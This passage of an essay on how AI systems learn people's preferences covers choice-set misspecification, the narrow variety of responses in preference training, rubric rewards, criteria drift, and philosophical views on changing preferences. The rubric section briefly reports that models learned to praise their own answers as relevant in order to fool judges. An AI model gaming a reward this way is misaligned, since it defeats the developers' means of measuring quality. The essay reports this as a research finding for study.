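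These benchmarks therefore can't distinguish preference discovery from preference construction. They also can't penalise an assistant for creating a want, because simulated users never adopt one that isn't in their target. If an assistant mentions ten features and two match the target, it gets credit for those two, and the other eight don't lower its score. A real person might come to want several of the eight, which matters all the more if the seller profits from them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that an assistant would have more influence over what people end up wanting if those people started with no direction at all.

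Simulated users also can't change their minds about an idea they liked. Kim and colleagues found only four people who had clearly reversed a preference in their 75 real conversations. But the participants spent about 15 minutes on a piece of writing for a study. Someone choosing a flat has more time and more reason to reconsider.

Studies of real people don't use a hidden target, but this makes success harder to define. In Mallavarapu and Gu's study of writing sliders, writers said what they intended to change before they saw any sliders. Afterwards, they all agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make.

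The two sets of answers suggest that the sliders affected writers in different ways. One writer had wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised a slider for formality as what they meant, so the slider seems only to have given them a better word. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and liked a slider labelled "Dissonance" that they "couldn't think of how to describe". That could be the same wish made more precise. A third didn't know what to ask for and picked vividness and sensory detail from the sliders on offer, but might have picked something quite different from another set.

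Writers wanted to use the sliders and felt that they made revising much easier, but they weren't noticeably more likely to feel that they had succeeded or that the text matched what they had in mind. The comparison is a little unfair to the sliders, because writers weren't allowed to type instructions while using them.

An experiment could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people different suggestions and checking whether their preferences converge, the same test as for repeated practice. One group of renters might first see flats with gardens and another flats with plenty of storage, then both would see the full range and choose. If each group still wanted the feature it had seen first, the suggestions would probably have created much of the difference. Viappiani and colleagues came close to this design by having students review every listing at the end, but they compared suggestions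 with no suggestions rather than one set of suggestions with another.

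## How option sets shape what a value-learning system infers

An assistant can also learn what a renter wants by watching what they choose. But a choice shows only that the renter preferred one option to the others they had in mind, so what the assistant should conclude depends on those alternatives.

### Inferring values from a choice

Researchers usually model choices with this formula:

P(a | menu) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

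The sum runs over every option b on the menu, including a. R(a) is how much option a is worth to the person, and β is how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula developers use to train reward models.

A value-learning system uses the formula to infer a person's values from their choice. It starts with a probability for each possible set of values, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that would have made the choice likely.

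The formula assumes that adding an option never changes the relative chances of choosing the others. Decoys show that this is sometimes false. Even if people chose exactly as the formula predicts, a system could still draw the wrong conclusion if it were mistaken about which options they were choosing from.

Suppose there are three kinds of home. A is worth 1 to the renter and B is worth 0. C is a flat in a housing cooperative, and the assistant assigns equal probability to its being worth 3 or 0. The renter has never heard of housing cooperatives and picks A. With β = 1, what the assistant concludes about C's worth depends on which options it assumes the renter was choosing from.

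| Assumed menu | Chance of picking A if C is worth 3 | Chance of picking A if C is worth 0 | Chance that C is worth 3, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 11% | 58% | 17% |
| A and B | 73% | 73% | 50% |

An assistant that wrongly assumes the renter considered C will treat the choice of A as evidence against C, because a renter who had considered C and found it valuable would probably have picked it. If the assistant has the correct list of options the renter considered, which leaves out C, the choice of A gives it no evidence about C.

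The mistake changes what the assistant recommends. Before the renter's choice, C had an expected value of 1.5, more than A, so it was worth showing to the renter. Once the assistant puts the chance that C is valuable at 17%, C's expected value drops to about 0.5, so the assistant will stick with A and the renter may never hear of C. The error grows with more data, and if the renter picks A three times, the assistant's estimate of the chance that C is valuable falls below 1%.

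The assistant could avoid most of this by accounting for its uncertainty about which options the renter knows about. If it assigns a 50% chance that the renter has never heard of C, its estimate of the chance that C is valuable falls to 39% after one choice of A and is 40% after three. The estimate stops falling because repeated choices of A also suggest that the renter doesn't know about C.

### Which mistakes about the menu do most harm

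In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

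The researchers simulated a robot crossing a grid containing lava and tested five kinds of mistake it could make about which routes a person was choosing from. A simulated person showed the robot the best route they knew, and the robot inferred how much they minded lava and long journeys. The robot then chose its own route. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse this route was, by the person's true values, than the one the robot would have chosen without the mistake. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

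| Did the person know the best route? | Routes the robot thought they knew | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some wrongly included | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some wrongly included | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often did no worse despite being wrong. But the mistakes in the last row sometimes led to very high regret, up to 24.7. In the worst cases, the person knew only bad routes and picked the least bad one. The robot wrongly assumed they had chosen from a list that left out the even worse routes and included better ones. The person's choice was the worst on that list, so the robot inferred that they liked lava.

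A renter who knows of only two affordable flats, 50 and 60 minutes from the office, might take the nearer one. An assistant that thinks they chose from flats 20, 30 and 50 minutes away, all at the same rent, will conclude that they enjoy commuting.

Wrongly including a single option can make a robot badly misjudge a person's values. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The robot's model of the person's options also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the resulting regret was 0.666.

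Freedman and colleagues also prove that mistakes about which options a person had can cancel out on average. This happens if the person would choose the same option from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse. The second condition seems unlikely to hold for an assistant with access to every listing in a city, because it will usually overestimate how many of them a renter has seen.

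They suggest erring towards assuming that people considered many options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But the assistant made the same assumption when it went wrong about housing cooperatives. If C is valuable, the assistant's mistake belongs in the fourth row of the table, which had an average regret of 0.228. The simulations also drew the sets of routes mostly at random, whereas people overlook options for particular reasons, such as dull packaging or a language they don't read.

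Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could check its assumptions with the person. An assistant could ask a renter which other flats they looked at, or whether they had considered a housing cooperative. It has less to ask if it chose the shortlist itself, which is one advantage of showing options before trying to learn from choices. But it may still need to ask which listings the renter read, because someone who received forty may have read only five.

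### When the model writes the menu

Developers who train a language model on comparisons know which options people saw, because they supply them. The options are usually two to four responses that the model wrote, so people never judge a response that the model doesn't write. The reward model can still score such a response, but only by extrapolating from the responses people did compare. Training also usually penalizes the assistant for straying from the starting model, which discourages responses that the starting model would rarely have written.

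*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, people's choices between them can't show that anyone wanted one that drew on faith.

To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. Three of the replies were written to express different values, such as traditional versus secular values, or "survival" values (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost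 all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

Some of the variation among people may be noise, since each person's score for a pair of values averages only a handful of choices. The lack of variety in the models' replies is clearer. The table shows the share of four-reply sets, averaged across models, in which at least one reply expressed a given value.

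| How the model wrote the four replies | Traditional | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 15% | 30% |
| Together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values" | 60% | 53% |

Zhang and colleagues call the second method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They then tested whether models could learn each set of values from comparisons. Training on replies written separately, even by 21 different models, produced results that barely differed from the original model's. Models trained on the more varied replies expressed the intended value better than the original about 70–90% of the time.

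A version of GPT-4o both picked the preferred replies for training and judged the results, so this experiment shows that the models learned GPT-4o's criteria. Because the judge was the same throughout, it still shows that the set of options matters. But the instruction asked for diverse values, which is also what the researchers measured. The same instruction might do little for someone who wants a shorter answer, or one that asks a question first.

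Researchers disagree about how similar language models' responses are in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was above 0.8, whereas random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

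Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question will always look more alike than answers to unrelated ones. When two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, their similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 20–32% of cases. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of their similarity remains unexplained. But neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

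Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the rest were more varied than the original description suggests and included candles, pickpockets and glaciers. They argue that better prompts can bring out these alternatives without retraining because the alternatives already exist, and they found that prompting did increase diversity.

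In training from comparisons, though, an alternative has to appear on a very small menu to be chosen. If people compared two metaphors drawn at random from this pool, both would mention a river about 65% of the time, and only about 6% of pairs would include a glacier. Even with four metaphors, a glacier would appear on only about 11% of menus, so someone who would love the glacier would rarely get to choose it.

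Training may make this worse. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers collect training data, explains that alignment often concentrates a model's output on a narrow set of preferred responses. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites evidence that even leading models are much less diverse than people, especially after extensive alignment training. Developers repeat the cycle of comparison and training, so the responses that win one round help determine the options people get in the next.

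Researchers are working on remedies at several stages. The survey describes Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several plausible responses and how likely each one is, and DivPO, which keeps good but rare responses when selecting training data. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes training a model to give different kinds of answers depending on markers in its input. But variety alone isn't enough, because if a menu contains one good response and three bad ones, people's choices will show only that they prefer good responses.

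A varied set of options also doesn't help if the reward model can't represent disagreement. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's judgements of each response or pair, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. If half of people prefer the religious reply and half the secular one, a single score for each reply will make it look as if everyone finds them equally good, even though hardly anyone may.

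### Criteria that change as people see outputs

Developers can write down what makes a response good instead of relying on comparisons alone, but people may not know their criteria until they have seen some responses. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this problem criteria drift.

In one study, nine people who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or organisations, from each of 100 tweets. Participants could write criteria for a good answer, ask the tool to suggest some, or start by grading answers as good or bad. EvalGen then turned the criteria into automatic checks and selected the checks that best matched the participant's grades.

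Participants' criteria changed as they graded. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others kept a criterion but changed what it meant. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether the model should extract "Nike" from "#Nike" until they saw it do so. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," they said.

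Only two participants chose to grade answers before setting any criteria, and both found it useful. Another participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But even those who graded first later refined their criteria, so looking at a few answers wasn't enough to finalize them.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people and mostly one task, but it fits what Bond and colleagues found about the objectives people leave out. Shankar and colleagues didn't test whether the revised criteria were better. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict for their purposes, or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do.

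Experience with criteria doesn't necessarily make people better at applying them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria without clearly becoming more accurate. For instance, they confused correctness with depth and merged criteria that were meant to be separate. People may therefore reinterpret a criterion because they are confused as well as because they have learned something.

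### Rubrics written in advance

Criteria drift is a problem for a training method in which developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each request. A language model checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the response's reward is

Reward = Σ wₖsₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Negative weights penalise faults. As with a renter's list of objectives, anything the author forgets gets a weight of zero.

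*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other usefully notes that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Models can also exploit gaps in a rubric. In earlier research, they learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant, which often fooled the judge.

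The error in each training step is provably at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. This is a reason to look for missing criteria, but the proof assumes the weights on the existing criteria are right. Adding a criterion people don't care about would also introduce error.

The OnlineRubrics method looks for missing criteria during training. A language model compares responses from the current model with ones from an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. The table shows how Qwen-2.5-7B did on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The last column corrects for the benchmark's tendency to favour long responses.

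| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Rubrics written by people in advance | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus criteria from looking at single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus criteria from comparing responses | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing two responses produced more useful criteria than looking at one, much as Hsee's participants gave more weight to a dictionary's number of entries when they saw two dictionaries. But correcting for length removes most of the gain, and the fixed list of general requirements did just as well on the corrected measure. The evidence for revising rubrics is stronger on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, where comparing responses raised the win rate from 52.4% to 56.5%, while the general requirements reached 53.8%.

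If seeing outputs helps, a developer might still wonder whether to keep revising the rubric or revise it once and then leave it unchanged. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-5.1 revised the rubrics during training, using a record of earlier problems and revisions. The researchers also trained the model again from the start with the final rubrics, without revising them further.

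| Rubric | Science questions | Medical advice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised throughout, without the record | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final revised version, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised throughout, with the record | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

The final version did almost as well as continual revision. This suggests that a fixed rubric can work well if its author has seen enough outputs before fixing it. Someone evaluating a model could draft a rubric, grade a varied sample of responses, revise the rubric and then regrade everything with the final version. Regrading would also stop people from giving a bad grade to an answer they no longer think is bad to stay consistent with their earlier grades, as one of Shankar's participants did twice.

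However, these scores measure performance on benchmarks, and no person took part in revising the rubrics. An AI system that revises a rubric may improve it by its own standards without bringing it closer to what people want. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI editor clarified the wording of rubrics without new human judgements. AI judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves rubrics by testing them on pairs of invented responses, but relies on a language model to compare the responses.

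Who writes the rubric can matter a great deal. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that two experienced evaluators picked the better of two responses 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but 61% of the time with rubrics written by a version of Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Someone still has to decide which differences between responses matter, even if a language model can help people notice them.

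Broad principles, such as "be helpful" or "respect the user's autonomy", avoid some of these problems. They don't try to list every feature of a good response, so they are less likely to need new entries when a model does something unexpected. But their meaning can still drift, as it did with "proper nouns", even if the wording stays the same. Developers who write principles in advance could keep examples of how people applied them, to tell when the interpretation has changed.

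### When the same menu gets a different answer

People also change their answers when the options stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes.

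Participants completed up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The analysis included the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

Between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the pair of patients. People were more consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less so when the case was close or they took many features into account.

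The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well each person's models agreed across sessions. When they split people at the median on both measures, 147 were relatively stable in both their answers and their models, and 153 were relatively unstable in both. These numbers don't show what share of people changed their moral views, because a median split puts about half the group in the unstable category however stable people are.

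People who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict than people who were stable on both. Neural networks trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but that model was less accurate than the individual networks for every group.

Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer only 80% of the time, even a perfect model of their views will be wrong about 20% of the time. The change over time is more informative, because steady random noise would make predictions equally bad in every session. The researchers trained models on four sessions. For the unstable group, the models from three of those sessions made more errors as more questions passed since training. This suggests that people had changed how they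 decided, although they might also have become more careless.

Even a lasting change is hard to interpret. Over the sessions, more consistent participants relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would predict, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change but not necessarily the second, and that it can't distinguish the two from choices alone. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

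The participants were mostly members of the public making imaginary decisions, and a renter choosing a real flat may be more consistent. But the study shows why an assistant shouldn't attribute every change of mind to the options it has just shown, since some renters would have given a different answer anyway. The assistant could estimate how many by asking a few renters the same question twice without showing them anything new in between.

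It also has to decide how quickly to update its view of what someone wants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a simple rule in a simulation of people and their assistants:

New estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × current values

With λ = 0.1, one careless answer moves the estimate only a tenth of the way toward that answer, but five updates after a real change of mind, the estimate has moved only 41% of the way to the user's new values. With λ = 0.5, it has moved 97% of the way, but one careless answer moves it halfway. In the simulation, an assistant that kept an old estimate could also keep its user attached to outdated values, though the researchers built that influence into the model.

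An assistant can vary λ from answer to answer. It can update at once if a renter changed their mind because of something they learned, and otherwise wait to see whether they give the same answer next week.

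## Whose preference counts when seeing options has changed it

Suppose a renter asks for a flat on a quiet street, sees a few in lively districts, and now wants one of those instead. A week later, they still want one. They can sign only one lease, so someone has to decide whether to follow the first request, the second, or the one the renter would make if they knew everything relevant about living in both kinds of place. Philosophers have defended all three answers, mostly in arguments about what makes a life go well for the person living it.

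### The earlier request and the later one

The later preference has an obvious advantage because people are more likely to still have it when they get what they asked for. Heathwood, discussing a problem raised by the philosopher Richard Brandt, imagines someone who has always wanted rock and roll on their fiftieth birthday, but whose tastes change to easy listening a week before. Few people would insist on rock because the wish for it had lasted longer. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, describes someone who wants to climb Everest in two years, develops an aversion to the idea, and is then forced to climb it anyway. It is hard to see the climb as a benefit just because it fulfils an old wish.

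In the birthday and Everest cases, though, the new preference lasts until the event. The renter's new taste has lasted only through a few viewings, but they will live in the flat for a year, including weeknights when the bar downstairs closes at two. Simon and colleagues found shifts in the preferences of students choosing a job, but these had mostly faded a week later. If the renter's taste for nightlife fades after they move in, their earlier request was the better guide. So the birthday and Everest cases support following whichever preference will last, which may not be the latest one.

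The earlier request for quiet might also bind the renter as a kind of commitment. Parfit (1973) argued that past commitments bind people less as the psychological connections between their earlier and later selves weaken. A few weeks of viewings hardly weaken those connections, so the renter can't disown the request as somebody else's. But the request isn't a promise, and the renter can normally withdraw it. The exception is a renter who made the request to restrain themselves, perhaps because they always choose flats near bars and then can't sleep.

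Going by the later preference sometimes gives no answer. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers a person who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. Similarly, a renter might miss the bars if they live on a quiet street and want quiet if they live near the bars.

### What the renter would want if fully informed

Brandt and Peter Railton both proposed judging preferences by what people would want if they were better informed. In 1979 Brandt gave authority to desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Railton imagined turning a person, A, into A+, who has complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which A+ tells us "what he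 would want his non-idealized self A to want".

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the first four steps of the argument for such a view, and Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains the last two:

1. What is good for people depends on what they themselves want.
2. People sometimes want things because they are mistaken about them. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible.
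3. A desire like this is for the thing as the person imagines it, and not for the thing as it is.
4. The desires that count are therefore the ones people would have if they knew what every option would really be like.
5. But fully informed people have different needs. Someone who has tasted hundreds of wines may want an expensive bottle that a beginner would hardly enjoy.
6. What is good for people is therefore what their fully informed selves would want them to want.

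If this is right, each of the renter's two requests counts only if a fully informed version of the renter would want them to have what they requested. When they made the request doesn't give it authority.

David Enoch objects to the fourth step with an analogy. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and there would be no point in improving the watch. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good, why improve people's wants? Sobel replies that better information is about what the options are like, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. People running a careful ice cream tasting have tasters cleanse their palates and vary the order of the flavours, but they don't need to know in advance which flavour someone ought to like. Sobel's reply seems right, since a renter can find out how loud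 a street is by visiting at midnight without anyone assuming that quiet is better.

It is less clear that anyone could be fully informed. Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that people can't know what all their possible first kisses would be like, because after a few they can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. What people learn from an option depends on what they experienced before it. A renter might find living above a bar unbearable after living in a village, but might find the village dull if they had lived above the bar first. Ice cream tasters can try the flavours again in a different order, since each taste soon wears off, but nobody can return to how they were before a year in the city.

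Sobel considered a way round this, in which the informed self lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He thought it would fail, according to a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by the user crazy88. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it, and the process might drive the person insane.

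Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". People have to be sympathetic to appreciate the first and insensitive to appreciate the second. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would need to be so adaptable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

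Rosati also argues that people may not care what such an adviser wants for them, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it merely because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. She thinks the theory identifies people with their current motives and so neglects their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that those ideals are part of people's motives. A shy renter who wants to become more sociable already has a reason to consider a lively district, even if they don't enjoy such places yet.

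Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if being informed means knowing everything about one's options, rather than everything one is capable of knowing. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends a modest theory of this kind, which counts the preferences that people can actually form with accurate information and careful judgement, even if they don't know everything and aren't perfectly consistent. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's argument, similarly argues that nobody has to live through both a day of reading a good book and a day of being beaten up by angry baboons to know which is better.

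The modest theory is practical for choosing a flat, since the renter can visit on a Friday night and talk to the neighbours. But it may not settle what the renter should want. Shemmer imagines a person whose informed self converts to a religion, where the information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. It would be unreasonable for the unconverted person to convert just because the informed self would like them to. Similarly, an informed renter might come to love the noise without learning anything that shows a noisy street is better. Shemmer argues that requiring the informed self to be benevolent doesn't solve this, because being benevolent means promoting the person's good, which the theory was supposed to define.

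The LessWrong post connects these problems to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very advanced AI system should be guided by what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", among other improvements. According to crazy88 and their co-author, this proposal can tolerate more error than Railton's theory because it uses informed preferences to find out what is good for people, not to define it. They suggest simulating versions of a person who developed in different ways and having them vote and trade with one another. This would produce an answer when the versions disagree, but the answer would depend on which versions got a vote. They acknowledge that if most possible lives drove the person insane, a randomly chosen group of voters might be mostly insane.

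### Sour grapes

The renter may have asked for quiet because they had given up on anything else. Perhaps they spent ten years unable to afford a lively district and gradually decided such places were vulgar. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes concludes they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to what they think they can have. He used it to challenge utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from it, even though it thinks they are sour only because it can't have them.

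Martha Nussbaum has described a much more serious case, that of severely malnourished women she met in rural India whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and didn't consider themselves malnourished, because they knew no other way of living. A survey of what they wanted might have recorded contentment. People asked what they want before their options are widened can therefore express resignation, and this may not be apparent from their answers alone.

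But outsiders can be too quick to dismiss modest wishes. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have treated as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. It distinguishes them from irrational ones by the person's own appraisal. A dancer who takes up teaching after an injury and comes to love it hasn't deceived themselves about dancing. Elizabeth Barnes has objected to the use of adaptive preferences to discount what disabled people say about how well their lives are going.

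We can check a suspect preference by making the other option available. If the fox gets a ladder and eats the grapes, it probably wanted them all along. If it still walks away, we learn less, because it may dislike grapes or may have spent so long calling them sour that it no longer considers eating them. We can also check the beliefs behind the preference. The fox has never tasted these grapes, but a renter who hated living near bars has good evidence for wanting quiet, even if they couldn't afford to move back.

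### When a different menu is a reason to choose differently

People can have good reasons to choose differently from different menus, so a change of preference doesn't always require choosing between an authentic answer and a distorted one. In *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray describes a party where the host puts out a bowl of two mangos and two apples. Gray asks for a mango, but when an economist takes the other one, Gray asks for an apple instead, because it would be rude to take the last mango.

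This breaks a basic rule of consistency in economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If C(S) is the set of things a person would choose from menu S, the rule is:

If x and y are both in S, and x is in C(S) but y is not, then the person prefers x to y.

Gray chooses a mango over an apple from a full bowl, but chooses an apple when only one mango is left, because taking the last one would be impolite. Inferring Gray's preference from each choice alone would lead to the contradictory conclusions that Gray prefers mangos to apples and apples to mangos.

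Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, explains that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. Gray, for example, might be delighted if the host handed over the last mango. Menus can also contain information. In an older example from decision theory, a diner orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak after learning that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs, a sign of a good kitchen. Similarly, a renter who sees that several lively districts close their streets to traffic at night could infer that the city takes noise seriously, and reasonably stop insisting on a quiet street.

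Sen adds that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. They can then pick an option that they don't judge worse than any other, without having judged it best. The renter may have asked for quiet because they had to ask for something. If they had never really compared quiet with liveliness, they had no earlier judgement for their later request to reverse.

Defenders of the consistency rule can answer by describing the options in more detail. Taking the last mango is a different option from taking a mango when another is left, so Gray hasn't reversed a preference. Fumagalli notes that economists and philosophers can explain away various apparent inconsistencies this way. But with enough detail, they could explain away any inconsistency. They could say that a renter who switches to flat B because the list also contains a slightly worse flat wants "B next to a worse flat",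 and the effect of decoys would then count as a consistent preference.

The two cases differ in whether the person would accept the difference in the menu as a reason for their choice. Gray can say without embarrassment that taking the last mango would have been rude, but few renters would say they chose a flat because a worse one was shown beside it.

### When no description is enough

Some options may involve experiences so unfamiliar that describing them doesn't help people know what they want. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these experiences transformative and distinguishes two ways they change people. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something "she could not have learned without having that kind of experience" (Paul, quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). It is personally transformative if it substantially changes the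 person's point of view, for example by revising their core preferences.

In *LA Paul on Transformative Experiences*, an episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking, Paul discusses her best-known example, the chance to become a vampire. The change is irreversible, and everyone who has made it calls it "utterly indescribable". Her main real-life example is having a child. To choose rationally in the usual sense, people have to compare how good each outcome would be for them. They can't do that if they don't know what one of the outcomes is like, and if the choice will also change their preferences, they don't know which preferences to judge it by. Sebo and Paul (2021) argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that such choices limit people's ability to make plans that are informed, rational and authentic.

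Most adults have spent at least a few nights somewhere noisy, so moving to a lively district isn't as unfamiliar as becoming a vampire. But it could still change someone gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which can transform people through a series of steps, such as getting coffee with a new acquaintance, that aren't transformative individually. Similarly, a renter who moves for the restaurants may become a different sort of person over three years, which no viewing of the apartment could have shown them.

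One reply to Paul is that people can rely on others who have made the same choice. Sobel observes that we ask locals which restaurants are good, and nobody thinks this means following desires that aren't our own. Relying on others works well if people react to an experience in similar ways. But as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes, some people come out of a war kinder and others more callous, so a recruit may not be able to tell from a veteran's account which to expect.

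Another reply is that knowing what something feels like matters less than Paul assumes. *Against utilitarianism* cites Anton Tupa, who argues that someone can judge how good a life is from facts about it, without experiencing it. The renter can find out how well people sleep in the district and how many move out within a year. Such facts help if the renter already knows how much they care about sleep, but they don't solve the second half of Paul's problem, which is that the renter might come to care less about it.

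Paul answers that people can choose an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Even choices leading to hardship "are not without revelation", she writes in a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*. This helps explain why somebody might move to the city without being able to say what they expect to like about it. But people would discover something from any unfamiliar option, including a terrible one, so curiosity alone isn't enough to choose between them.

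### Does the person approve of how they changed?

We could look at how the renter got from the first preference to the second, instead of picking one as the real one. Under what we can call the endorsement criterion, a change is legitimate if the person approves of how it came about. This respects people's own judgement and doesn't require anyone to know everything, but it doesn't specify when they have to approve.

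People's approval after the fact is the easiest kind to get and the least reliable. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan called Bronze, which she prefers to the alternatives. If she had started with the expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred that. She would approve of either, so her approval can't show which default was better for her. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that life-changing choices often have this problem, because people may be happy with the result whichever way they choose.

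A change in people's preferences can also make them approve of the change. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that would replace a person's desires and attachments with new ones and make them happier over their lifetime. The person loves their partner, family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and would have had a very good life without the pill. Afterwards they would presumably be glad they took it, but their former partner would have reason to doubt that this settles whether they should have taken it.

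Requiring approval beforehand would let the person refuse the pill, but it gives too much power to the preferences people start with. The women Nussbaum met didn't think they were malnourished, so they might well have turned down a programme meant to make them dissatisfied with their diet. It would be strange to conclude that the programme wronged them by telling them the truth. Approval beforehand can also be too easy to get. A renter who agrees to "see something different" hasn't agreed to every method a letting agent might use to change their mind.

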